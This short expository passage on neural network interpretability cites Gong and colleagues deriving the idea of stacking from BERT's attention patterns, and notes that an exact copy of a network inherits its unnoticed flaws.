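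Understanding a network could still help to improve it. Gong and colleagues, for example, got the idea of stacking from BERT's attention patterns, though they didn't have to explain its individual weights. Copying a network without understanding it is also risky, because an exact copy starts with all of the source's behaviour, including any flaws its developers haven't noticed, and further training may not remove them.
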